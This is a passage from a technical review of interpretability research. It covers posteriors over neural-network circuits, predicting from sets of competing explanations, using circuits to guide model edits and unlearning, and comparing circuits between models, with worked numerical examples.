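The sampler can reach the last mask by two routes, each with a probability of 5%, which gives the required 10%. A mask with 12 units off has 479,001,600 routes, one for each order of switching them off, so a sampler that didn't correct for the number of routes would return such masks far too often. During training, the GFlowNet also learns a backward rule, $P_b$, which divides each mask's probability among the routes that lead to it.

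To find probabilities like those in the table without knowing the total score, the method treats probability as a fluid that flows from mask to mask. If $R(m)$ is a mask's score, the flow through the mask is $F(m) = R(m)/P(\text{stop} \mid m)$. For every mask $m$ and every mask $m'$ with one more unit off, training tries to make

$$F(m)\,P_f(m' \mid m) = F(m')\,P_b(m \mid m'),$$

where $P_f$ is the probability of the forward step. In the example, the flow through the starting mask is 4/0.4 = 10, and 35% of it, or 3.5, goes to the mask with only the first unit on. The flow through that mask is 3 divided by 6/7, which is also 3.5.

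If these equations hold everywhere, the samples follow the target distribution exactly. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* that it is unclear how close a GFlowNet gets when training resources are limited. Nam and colleagues could check how close theirs got because they had the exact distribution. Their GFlowNet needed about 1% of the computation, and its results look almost the same as the exact ones on a graph. Using one trained copy of the network, they compared 100,000 masks drawn from the GFlowNet with samples from the exact distribution. They measured correlation and two standard measures of the difference between distributions, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance. For each task, they also calculated how much two exact samples would differ by chance. The GFlowNet's errors are small but too regular to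 be chance. Its average result was within the 95% interval for chance differences on 10 of the 36 tasks for correlation, 6 for Jensen-Shannon divergence and 3 for Wasserstein distance.

Researchers can't run this check on a network too large to enumerate, which is where they would most need the approximation. Nam and colleagues also expect training to become harder as the number of units grows, because the sampler takes more steps and it is harder to tell which steps led to a good mask.

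### Posteriors over causal graphs

Bayesian methods are much better established in causal discovery, where researchers have calculated posteriors over whole graphs for decades. Their data come from noisy processes, so each graph implies a probability distribution over the data, which gives it a natural likelihood. A graph also has unknown parameters, such as the strength of each effect, and its likelihood is an average over their possible values. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that in some simple cases this average automatically penalises complicated models, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many datasets and so gives less to the one that occurred.

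The main obstacle is the number of possible graphs, which grows from 543 directed acyclic graphs with four variables to about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ with ten. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) uses GFlowNets to approximate the posterior, building each graph piece by piece, as Nam and colleagues build masks. The tests include small graphs, where the approximation can be compared with an exact posterior, and data on protein signalling in cells.

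The fixed-odds result also applies to Markov equivalent graphs, because common scoring rules give them the same likelihood on observational data. In the ice-cream example, the odds among the two chains and the fork therefore stay at their prior values. Deleu warns that choosing one equivalent graph arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions, since these graphs can have very different causal implications.

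Giving each graph the same prior also favours large classes. Three variables have 25 possible graphs in 11 equivalence classes. The class in which every pair of variables has a direct link contains six graphs and starts with a probability of 24%, while the graph without any links is alone in its class and starts with 4%. This imbalance grows rapidly with the number of variables, but giving each class the same prior would remove it.

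Bayesian variable selection is a closer parallel to circuit discovery. As *LinearPFN* (2026) explains, spike-and-slab regression returns a posterior over which effects are active, so every effect has a posterior inclusion probability. These probabilities are ambiguous in the same way as inclusion frequencies. If the data show that exactly one of two interchangeable variables is active, each may have a probability of 50%, but so may a variable about which the data contain no information. The joint distribution distinguishes the two cases, because in the first it gives a 100% probability that one of the pair is active.

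Researchers could apply the statistical approach to neural networks by treating the error in Yin and colleagues' linear formula as noise. As they recorded more activations, the posterior would narrow around the best linear approximation, even if the true relationships were far from linear. They could then be nearly certain of that approximation without knowing the mechanism.

### Larger models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a posterior over circuits in a large language model, though several methods produce something similar.

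*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) trains a probability distribution over sets of attention heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method draws a set of heads, patches them, measures how much the model's performance drops, and adjusts the distribution to favour sets that cause larger drops. Because it maximises the average score, the ideal result would put all the probability on the highest-scoring set. In the example with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it would always return the mask that scores 4, while a GFlowNet would return that mask 40% of the time. The paper uses the training process to rank the heads and does not present the distribution as a posterior.

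Their results also show how much a distribution over circuits would depend on the score. In GPT-2 small, a group of heads copies the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if an experimenter disables that group. Patching the main group reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.14, because the backups compensated, while patching the backups reduced it by 0.74. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held some later components at their normal values to stop them compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups. Switching from the first score to the second would therefore shift the greater weight from the backups to the main group.

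In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave each attention head in four Llama models a gate between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.7 reduces the head's output to 70% of its normal size. It isn't a 70% probability that the head belongs to the mechanism. They fitted the gates with ten random seeds. On grammar problems, between 68% and 73% of heads appeared helpful in at least one run, depending on the model, but no more than 1.5% did in all ten. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% of heads appeared helpful in every run. The variation across seeds is useful evidence of multiple solutions, but it depends on the fitting procedure and isn't derived from a prior or likelihood.

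*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) uses a posterior to describe how a network behaves. It models a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of two strategies, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises beyond them. The posterior gives the weights, which depend on how well each strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. A weight of 30% for memorising means that this strategy contributes 30% of the prediction, not that there is a 30% chance that the network memorises. A researcher could therefore assign these weights while being quite certain that the network mixes the two strategies.

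Posteriors over algorithms exist for systems known to be short programs. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) uses them as a standard for judging how well language models can infer a hidden program from its inputs and outputs. The researchers know which language the program is written in and can define a prior over every program that language can express. A trained network has no such known language, but a researcher could still use interchange interventions to calculate a posterior over a short list of candidate algorithms, as in the XOR example. Circuits are too numerous for an exact calculation over all of them. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, so a posterior over all of these would have to be estimated by sampling, and nobody could check the estimate against the exact answer.

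## What can be predicted from a set of explanations?

A researcher can run a network on any one new input, but cannot run it on every input that users might send or ablate every combination of components. People want explanations partly so that they can predict these untested cases. Explanations that pass the same tests may still make different predictions. A researcher can then report only the predictions that all the explanations share, give the range of predictions, or take a weighted average of them.

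### Four circuits and a new input

Suppose a network has three components, p, q and r. Each adds points to a score, and the network outputs the total or 6, whichever is smaller. On every tested input, p adds 4 points, and q and r add 3 each. A circuit passes if it outputs 6 when the components outside it are set to zero. Four circuits pass, namely the three pairs and the full network.

On a new input, p adds 3 points, q adds 2 and r adds 1. The table gives each circuit's prediction for this input, and for a tested input with one component ablated.

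| Case | {p,q} | {p,r} | {q,r} | {p,q,r} | Range | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested input | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New input | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 to 6 | 4.5 |
| Tested input, p ablated | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 to 6 | 4.5 |
| Tested input, q ablated | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 to 6 | 4.75 |
| Tested input, r ablated | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 to 6 | 4.75 |

The agreement rule works best for yes-or-no questions. If the network answers yes whenever its output is above 2, all four circuits predict yes for the new input, so the researcher can report yes. If the threshold is 3.5, {q,r} predicts no and the others predict yes, so the researcher makes no prediction. For a numerical question, the range is the narrowest interval that contains all four circuits' predictions.

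The average is 4.5, which none of the circuits predicts. Averaging gives the smallest expected squared error if the weights are the right probabilities. But the tested inputs cannot distinguish these circuits, so their relative weights come entirely from the prior. A researcher who distrusts large circuits might give {p,q,r} a weight of 10% and the others 30% each, which would lower the average to 4.2 but leave the range at 3 to 6.

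Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Listing ten slight variants of {q,r} would pull an equally weighted average towards 3 but hardly change the range. A single poor circuit, however, affects the range more than the average. If a loose tolerance admits one, the range may become too wide to be useful, however well the other circuits agree.

The network outputs 6 on the new input, which is within the range. The agreement rule and the range are always right if at least one member of the set gives the right answer. A complete passing set has such a member because it includes the full network, here {p,q,r}. But search methods usually return small circuits. A researcher who had found only the three circuits with two components would report a range of 3 to 5, which excludes 6. On another input, where each component adds 2 points, these three circuits would all predict 4, but the network would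 output 6. Circuits that agree can therefore still be wrong if they all leave out something that matters on the new input.

### Partial identification in econometrics

Economists have a well-developed theory of such ranges. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) reviews work on this idea since 1990, mostly on the effects of public policies. No one can both receive a treatment and go without it, so even unlimited data may not show which of two policies is better.

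Manski discusses an experiment on a known fraction of the population. The same arithmetic applies to a circuit tested on one kind of prompt. Suppose the circuit matches the network on 95% of these prompts, and they make up 80% of the prompts that users send. The match on the remaining 20% could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall match is between 76% and 96%. Testing more prompts of the same kind would make the 95% figure more precise, but the range would still be 20 points wide.

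The researcher can narrow the range by testing other kinds of prompt or by making an assumption. If they assume that the circuit is right on at least half of the untested prompts, the lower limit rises to 86%. This conclusion is stronger but easier to doubt, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Manski criticises economists who avoid reporting a range for the quantity of interest by estimating a different quantity that the data determine, such as a policy's effect on an unusual subgroup. He compares them to the drunk who looks for a lost key under a lamppost because the light is better there. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake if they report the smallest circuit's predictions when the question is what the network will do.

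Someone who needs a single number but has no credible weights can use minimax regret, a rule Manski favours for policy choices. It selects the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If a prediction is judged by the size of its error, that option is the midpoint of the range. In the example, the midpoint is 4.5, which is wrong by at most 1.5 if the range is right, while the weighted average of 4.2 could be wrong by 1.8.

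### A causal effect for every graph in a class

The closest precedent for predicting from a set of circuits is IDA, a method for causal graphs that Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann introduced in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2009). IDA calculates the effect of an intervention under each graph in a Markov equivalence class and reports all the results.

The ice-cream example had three equivalent graphs: a chain from sales through weather to accidents, the reversed chain, and a fork in which weather causes both. Suppose the relationships are linear and weather has a correlation of 0.5 with both sales and accidents. We measure a variable's effect as the change in accidents, in standard deviations, when an experimenter raises that variable by one standard deviation.

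| Effect on accidents | First chain | Reversed chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of hot weather | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Of ice-cream sales | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

If every value in a collection is positive, the effect must be positive. The smallest absolute value in a collection is a lower limit on the size of the effect. Here both lower limits are zero, so the data do not establish that either variable affects accidents, but the effect of weather is at most 0.5 and the effect of sales is at most 0.25.

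To find the effect of $X$ on $Y$ under one graph, IDA fits a linear regression that predicts $Y$ from $X$ and the direct causes of $X$ in that graph. The effect is the coefficient of $X$, or zero if $Y$ is a direct cause of $X$. Only the direct causes of $X$ matter, so the researcher can list the possible sets of direct causes instead of all the graphs. Maathuis and colleagues proved that this shortcut gives the same distinct effects as listing every graph. In their example, four graphs gave three different regressions because $X$ had the same direct cause in two of them.

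The shortcut doesn't record how many graphs imply each value. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) points out that this number sometimes matters. If six graphs imply an effect of 1 and one graph implies −1, we might guess that the effect is positive, but the set {1, −1} alone gives no reason for that guess. The guess treats every graph as equally probable, though, so it depends on a prior, as an average over circuits does.

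IDA successfully picked out strong effects in a test against real experiments. *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2010) applied IDA to the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures, then compared its predictions with experiments in which biologists had deleted 234 genes one at a time. Of the 50 largest predicted effects, 33 were among the strongest 10% of measured effects, compared with about five expected by chance and ten for the lasso. The test did not measure how often IDA's ranges contained the true effect.

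A range is also unreliable if the class behind it is wrong. IDA assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and it has to estimate the class from data. Maathuis and Nandy describe a test in which researchers shuffled the order of the genes in the same yeast data, which should not change the estimate. Each estimate had about 5,000 links, but only about 2,000 appeared under almost every order. Maathuis and Nandy add that IDA provides no measure of this uncertainty.

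Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent of IDA by running the same ablation in every passing circuit, as in the table of four circuits, but they rarely have the full set.

### Choosing the next experiment by disagreement

The cases on which circuits disagree are also the most useful to test. In the example, running the new input would distinguish all four circuits at once. If that input represents future inputs that the researcher wants to predict in advance, the researcher can still ablate one component on an input already tested.

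If the experimenter ablates p, two circuits predict 3 and two predict 6, so two will remain whatever the result. If the experimenter ablates q, the circuits predict 4, 6, 3 and 6, so one or two will remain. Ablating q is therefore the better choice, even though the average gap between two circuits' predictions is slightly larger for p (2 points compared with 1.83). The gap matters when predictions only have to match the result approximately. If the experimenter accepts errors of up to one point, predictions of 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart, and ablating p gives a clearer split.

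When the experimenter ablates q, the network outputs 6, which rules out {p,q} and {q,r}. The remaining circuits, {p,r} and {p,q,r}, predict 4 and 6 for the new input. The range of predictions therefore narrows from 3–6 to 4–6, and their equal-weight average rises from 4.5 to 5. Ablating p next would leave only {p,q,r}, which correctly predicts 6.

A researcher who started with only the three small circuits would do worse. Ablating q would leave only {p,r}, and the predicted range for the new input would shrink to a single value, 4, which is wrong. The researcher would discover the mistake only by continuing to test {p,r}. When p is ablated, {p,r} predicts 3 but the network outputs 6, so no circuit remains, which shows that the list never included an adequate explanation.

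*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* recommends using IDA to choose the experiments with the largest predicted effects. This suits biologists who want to know which genes to delete to find the ones that matter. Distinguishing between explanations requires experiments for which they predict different results. If every explanation predicts the same large effect, the experiment cannot distinguish between them, although it could still show that all of them are wrong.

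### Separating circuits in very small networks

The post series "Which Circuit Is It?", which includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, tried to distinguish circuits by testing them in new conditions. Its main network computes XOR with two hidden layers of two units each. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four ordinary inputs, and the series focused on two, numbered 34 and 44.

Testing on new inputs did not show which circuit was better. Both continued to follow the network about equally well when the experimenters added random noise to the inputs and when they used values far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1).

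This network was trained on noisy inputs, so it had learned roughly what to output near the four standard XOR inputs. A second network, trained with almost no noise, was much less constrained there, and its circuits differed more. Different tests favoured different circuits. Circuit 44 handled noise better than circuit 47, which did better outside the training range. Some circuits computed XOR more accurately under noise than the full network did. That would be an advantage in a replacement for the network, but an explanation should also predict the network's mistakes.

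More drastic interventions on the main network were not always more informative. When the experimenters set units inside the circuits to values in their normal range, circuit 34 followed the network slightly better than circuit 44. When they set those units to extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the units' response flattens out at extremes. When they set units outside the circuits to extreme values, every circuit failed. An experiment that all the circuits pass or all fail gives no reason to prefer one to another.

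Swapping activations between two inputs separated the circuits most clearly. Several circuits had perfect scores on tests of whether the circuit itself was sufficient or necessary. Circuit 34 alone scored highest on tests of whether the rest of the network could produce the answer without the circuit, or could spoil the answer if disturbed. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* concludes that such tests separate circuits better than the earlier ones did. But "circuit 34" specifies only which units to keep, and versions with the same units but different connections all had the same scores. The experiments therefore reduced the set of explanations but left more than one.

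### A mixture of readable rules

The weighted average has had a more direct trial on a network with 30 million parameters. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* trained this network to predict how people generalise from examples. In one task, a hidden program produces a few numbers between 1 and 100, and the network predicts whether people will expect it to produce another given number. The paper approximates the network's probability of answering yes to a number $x$ by

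$$(1-\gamma)\sum_h w_h\,\mathbf{1}[h \text{ includes } x] + \frac{\gamma}{2},$$

where each $h$ is a readable rule, the weights $w_h$ add up to 1, and $\gamma$ allows for random answers. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that best match the network, with a penalty for spreading them over many rules.

After the examples 8, 80 and 48, the largest weights were 0.26 for "multiples of 8", 0.24 for "ending in 8" and 0.17 for "even numbers". All three rules include 88, so together they contribute 0.67 to its probability, before the adjustment for random answers. They contribute 0.43 to the probability of 16, which doesn't end in 8, and 0.41 to that of 18, which isn't a multiple of 8. Reporting only the top rule would wrongly imply that the network excludes 18.

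One test of the method used a network trained only to imitate a Bayesian model, with examples generated from known rules. The true rule received the largest weight in 97.1% of cases for mathematical rules such as "multiples of 8", but in only 1.9% for intervals such as "20 to 40". The low figure for intervals may matter little for prediction, because "20 to 41" gives almost the same answers as "20 to 40". In a separate task with logical rules, the true rule received the largest weight in 99.2% of cases, but the method only had to choose from a limited list.

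These results support the mixture as a readable summary of the network's answers, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict new ones. In the number task, the fit used all the integers from 1 to 100, so none were left to test its predictions. The method also uses only the network's outputs. A network could produce the same probabilities without representing any of the three rules, so the mixture does not predict the effect of an ablation.

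### Language models

For language models, researchers have mostly tested how well individual circuits carry over to new conditions, with mixed results. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits kept their accuracy on other test data, but Geng and colleagues' faithfulness scores often ranked circuits wrongly. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found that the measured faithfulness of three published circuits depended heavily on the ablation method. Under a more precise method, two of them, including the one for indirect-object identification, were much less faithful than reported. The choice of ablation method may therefore change which circuits a researcher rejects for failing a test.

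As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested predictions from a set of circuits on a large language model. There are no published figures on how often a prediction is right when all the circuits agree, how often the model's output falls within the range of their predictions, or whether a weighted average of those predictions is more accurate than the best single circuit.

A first test could use the 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. A researcher could record each circuit's predictions for a new kind of prompt, such as one that repeats both names, and then run the full model to check them. The main risk is that the circuits would share errors. The same search method found all 20, always with excluded edges set to zero, so they might agree on a new prompt because of that method and not because of how GPT-2 works.

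## How can a set of explanations guide edits to a model?

Developers edit a trained model either to remove a behaviour, such as giving instructions for a cyberattack, or to change one, such as naming a company's former chief executive when asked for the current one. The two aims require different targets for the edit, and both are harder when several circuits can produce the behaviour.

### Removing a behaviour and changing it

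To remove a behaviour, an edit has to disable a blocking set, which contains at least one component of every passing circuit. Disabling a single circuit may not be enough. In the four-component network, where a circuit needs a and at least one of b and c, the blocking sets include {a} and {b,c}. If a researcher has found only the circuit {a,c} and disables c, the behaviour continues because {a,b} still works. Disabling both a and c stops it, but only because every passing circuit needs a. In the earlier network with two independent pathways, the behaviour would continue even if the researcher disabled one whole pathway.

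An edit that stops a behaviour may still have missed some of the circuits that can produce it. When the test is not monotone, a network that fails as a whole can still contain a smaller circuit that works. GPT-2 small seems to contain one after the three edges described earlier are removed. Further training might bring such a circuit back into use.

Suppose a network still names Smith as a company's chief executive, but the right answer is now Jones. Components *b* and *c* each look up the name and send it to *a*, which outputs whichever name it receives more strongly. If an editor rewrites only *c*, then *a* receives Smith from *b* and Jones from *c*, and the result is a tie. To correct the answer, the editor can rewrite both *b* and *c*, or rewrite *a*, which all routes use. Rewriting *a* is riskier because it may also handle questions about other companies.

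A shortcut is to make c send Jones strongly enough to outweigh b. The network then gives the right answer, but b still holds the old name, so the network could answer Smith again if anything weakens c.

Yavuz's riddles show the difference between the two aims in real language models. An editor who only removes an answer doesn't control what replaces it. Besides patching one group of neurons for each riddle, Yavuz set another group to zero. Patching typically raised the score of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the final answer by 3.7. Zeroing lowered the final answer's score more, by 5.4, but raised the intermediate answer's by only 2.7. When asked where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen3-1.7B normally answers Italy. Patching made it answer Leonardo da Vinci, the intermediate answer, while zeroing made it answer France, which is neither the intermediate nor the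 final answer.

### Choosing an edit when the explanations disagree

A researcher can test an edit on some prompts and use the explanations to predict what it might do on the rest. Suppose that disabling b stops an unwanted behaviour on every tested prompt, but on other prompts c might do what b does. The researcher then has three explanations of what happens on new prompts: a works only with b, only with c, or with either.

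Every edit also has side effects. Suppose disabling b lowers performance on other tasks by 5 points, disabling c by 15, disabling both by 20 and disabling a by 30. Each total in the table is this loss plus the percentage of new prompts on which the behaviour survives, so lower totals are better. The average weights the first explanation at 90% and the others at 5% each, according to their probabilities.

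| Edit | a works only with b | a works only with c | a works with either | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable b | 5 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 15 |
| Disable c | 115 | 15 | 115 | 115 | 110 |
| Disable b and c | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Disable a | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A worst-case rule selects the edit with the lowest maximum total, which disables both b and c. An average-case rule selects the edit with the lowest average total, which disables only b and leaves a 10% chance that the behaviour survives on new prompts. The rules differ here only because edits have side effects. Without side effects, both rules would select edits that block every route.

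The average depends on the probabilities, so if the first explanation's probability fell below 85%, the average-case rule would also disable both b and c. When the tests can't separate the explanations, the choice of edit therefore depends on the prior.

The worst case depends on which explanations are in the set. If the researcher added a fourth, in which a works only with d on new prompts, disabling b and c would have a worst case of 120. Under the rule, the researcher would then disable a instead, however improbable the fourth explanation was. That caution may be appropriate for dangerous knowledge, but it's excessive for a minor nuisance.

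*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) gives a worst-case guarantee over inputs rather than explanations. It proves that disabling a circuit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a continuous region, in networks ranging from toy examples to a standard transformer. Within that region, the editor doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the proof is about the edited network itself, but the editor still has to choose between explanations for inputs outside it.

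### Does finding where a fact is stored help to edit it?

All of this assumes that knowing the mechanism helps an editor choose a target. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a version of that assumption on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and were surprised by the result.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate each of 652 facts that the model knew. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in a sentence about its location, and then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. In this example, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers, so a return to 0.462 would be an effect of 0.5.

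They then rewrote each fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Their measure of success was how far the edit raised that answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. If edits worked best where a fact is stored, this correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

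ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation for tracing to explain. That can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods and with other aims, including erasing a fact. Across these variants, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

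They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. An edit to one layer can then override what other layers contribute, just as c can outweigh b.

Later studies of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, found similar problems. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of the belief that modifying specific parameters effectively removes unwanted knowledge, and concluded that the belief does not hold.

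Some results are more favourable. Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, found that a better way of choosing which parameters to retrain improved the trade-off between forgetting and accuracy. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove a targeted capability. The unintended damage from an edit also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model and found that, under all three unlearning methods, models with more separate knowledge lost less of what they were meant to retain.

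These studies share the difficulty that nobody knows where an ordinary model really stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided it by choosing the location themselves. They divided invented people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be retained, and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on their personal details. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

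One study scored each unlearning method by the probability that it changed a weight holding the unwanted data more distinctively than a weight elsewhere, so random changes would score 0.5. The method that best stopped the smaller model from revealing email addresses scored only 0.515. It had changed the model's answers without concentrating its changes on the weights that stored the addresses. A simple method given the right location scored 0.915.

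Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details to see whether the removed details would return. Models edited using the right location leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best ordinary method prevented leaks of phone and driver's licence numbers equally well. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to a known set of weights, so these results show what an editor could gain from knowing the right location, not that current methods can find it.

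The two experiments are compatible because they measure success differently. Hase and colleagues measured the model's answer immediately after the edit, and overrides in many places in the model can change that answer. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the old information could return, which is possible because an override can leave that information intact.

### Edits guided by circuits

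*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest practical method to targeting a blocking set. The method finds one circuit for the knowledge to be forgotten and another for a skill to be retained, then works out which components act like AND gates and which like OR gates. Switching off an AND gate requires disabling only one of its inputs, while switching off an OR gate requires disabling all of them. A logic solver then looks for an assignment that switches the first circuit off and leaves the second on.

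In the four-component network, the unwanted behaviour has the formula "a AND (b OR c)". If the retained skill needs a, the solver keeps a and marks b and c for removal. If the skill needs both a and b, no assignment can remove the behaviour and keep the skill. CLUE calls the neurons that cause such a contradiction "conflict neurons" and retrains them on both the forgetting and the retaining objectives. It retrains neurons needed only for the unwanted knowledge on the forgetting objective alone.

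One experiment used CLUE to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks from a model while retaining its ability to classify sentiment. About 44% of neurons were in conflict between the two goals, and fewer than 4% could be retrained on forgetting alone. Accuracy on the cyberattack questions fell from 55.5% to 26.7%, and accuracy on sentiment ended at 91.0%. With the strongest rival localisation method, cyberattack accuracy ended at 29.2% and sentiment accuracy at 77.1%. But average accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell from 62.4% to about 38% under both methods, so CLUE protected little beyond sentiment classification.

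CLUE can represent backups inside the circuit it finds, but not routes that the circuit search missed. Forgetting improved when the circuits included more of the network. This may be because the larger circuits covered routes that smaller ones missed, or because the method then retrained more neurons.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that passes a discovered circuit directly to an editing method. CircuitKIT can restrict ROME and a related method to layers in the circuit, but the paper reports no results for such edits.

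One study of fine-tuning and pruning found that fine-tuning only the top-ranked 30% of components was no better than fine-tuning a random 30%. On average across two models and eight ranking methods, not all of which were based on circuits, random selection gave accuracy 0.1 percentage points higher.

The choice mattered much more when pruning removed the 30% of components ranked least important. One circuit method preserved 98.6% of a model's accuracy on a question-answering task and another preserved 57.1%, compared with 51.9% for random removal. Yet across ten ranking methods, those with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). This correlation comes from one model and one task, but it is a reason not to choose an edit target by its faithfulness score.

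CircuitKIT also defines a measure of how consistently an edit works when researchers rediscover the circuit and repeat the edit. This measure would be useful to anyone with a set of circuits, but Seth and colleagues have not yet computed it. No one appears to have compared edit targets taken from several circuits with targets taken from one. In a fair comparison, both edits would change the same number of components, and researchers would then measure side effects and test whether fine-tuning restores the behaviour.

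Researchers can already check whether a single target has a backup by removing it and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, and found no strong backup in any of four models. Both searches used the same method, so the second may have missed the same circuits as the first, but the result suggests that some behaviours have few alternative circuits.

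An edit that fails to remove a behaviour can also have more than one explanation. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) set four features associated with an unwanted behaviour to zero, but the behaviour still occurred 88% of the time. The paper attributes this to redundant circuits. However, amplifying the same features had no significant effect either, so they may not have been part of the cause.

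### If the edit works, does the mechanism matter?

Once an edit succeeds, the mechanism matters little to a developer who needs a different answer on prompts like those already tested and has measured the side effects. ROME, for example, works well even though causal tracing doesn't predict where it will work.

But a successful edit doesn't show which explanation was right. In the chief executive example, d plays no part in the original behaviour, but an editor could still train it to write Jones directly to the output, strongly enough to outweigh a. That success is compatible with every explanation in the set, so it can't help to choose between them. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edits at random locations in language models could be as effective as retraining the full model to behave as desired.

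Disabling a component c is more informative than rewriting it, because disabling adds no new answer to the network. If the behaviour continues without c, c was not essential. But if an optimised edit to c makes the network output "Jones", the name may have come entirely from the edit.

If the old mechanism survives an edit, the edit may be reversible. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) studied methods that locate a fact and then edit it. A single sparse mask on the edited model reversed more than 70% of edits that the researchers had not used to find the mask. The original facts were still in the model, and the edits had mostly suppressed their retrieval. Applying the mask during editing lowered the success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that many edits relied on the same override. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) likewise found attention heads, mostly in later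 layers, that remained active after unlearning.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends inspecting a model's parameters as well as its behaviour. In the example, disabling d after the edit would bring Smith back and show that the routes through b and c were still intact.

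## How can two models be compared if neither has a unique explanation?

Researchers often want to know whether two models do a task in the same way. They may hope that findings from a small model apply to a larger one, or suspect that further training has changed how a model works. Comparing one circuit from each model can give the wrong answer when a model has several passing circuits.

### Differences between models and within them

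In M, the earlier four-component network, a circuit passes if it contains a and at least one of b and c. Network N has no backup, so a circuit passes only if it contains both a and b. Suppose a researcher searches two identical copies of M once each, and gets {a,c} from the first and {a,b} from the second. These circuits share only one of three components. A search of N also returns {a,b}. From these results, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the two copies of M differ and that the second copy is the same as N.

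The remedy is to search each network many times and judge the difference between networks against the spread within each. Let the difference between two circuits be 1 minus their overlap. If the search tries components in random order, it returns {a,b} and {a,c} equally often from M. Two circuits from M therefore match half the time and differ by 2/3 the other half, which is an average difference of 1/3. Circuits from N never differ from each other, and a circuit from M differs from one from N by 1/3 on average. If $B$ is the average difference between two networks, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the averages within each, the excess is

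$$E = 2B - W_1 - W_2.$$

Statisticians call this the energy distance. It is 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for two copies of M, and 2/3 − 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 for M and N. Both within-network averages are needed because $B$ is 1/3 in both comparisons, the same as M's own spread. A researcher who checked only M's spread could not tell N from another copy of M.

The searches also have to use the same settings. If the researcher always tries removing b first in one copy of M and c first in the other, the first search always returns {a,c} and the second always returns {a,b}, so $E$ is 4/3 even though the networks are identical. Two research groups could easily make this mistake, since Mahale found that different but defensible settings can produce non-interchangeable circuits even for the same model. But using one fixed order for both networks can hide a real difference. If the search always tries c first, it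 returns {a,b} from both M and N, and the researcher misses the backup.

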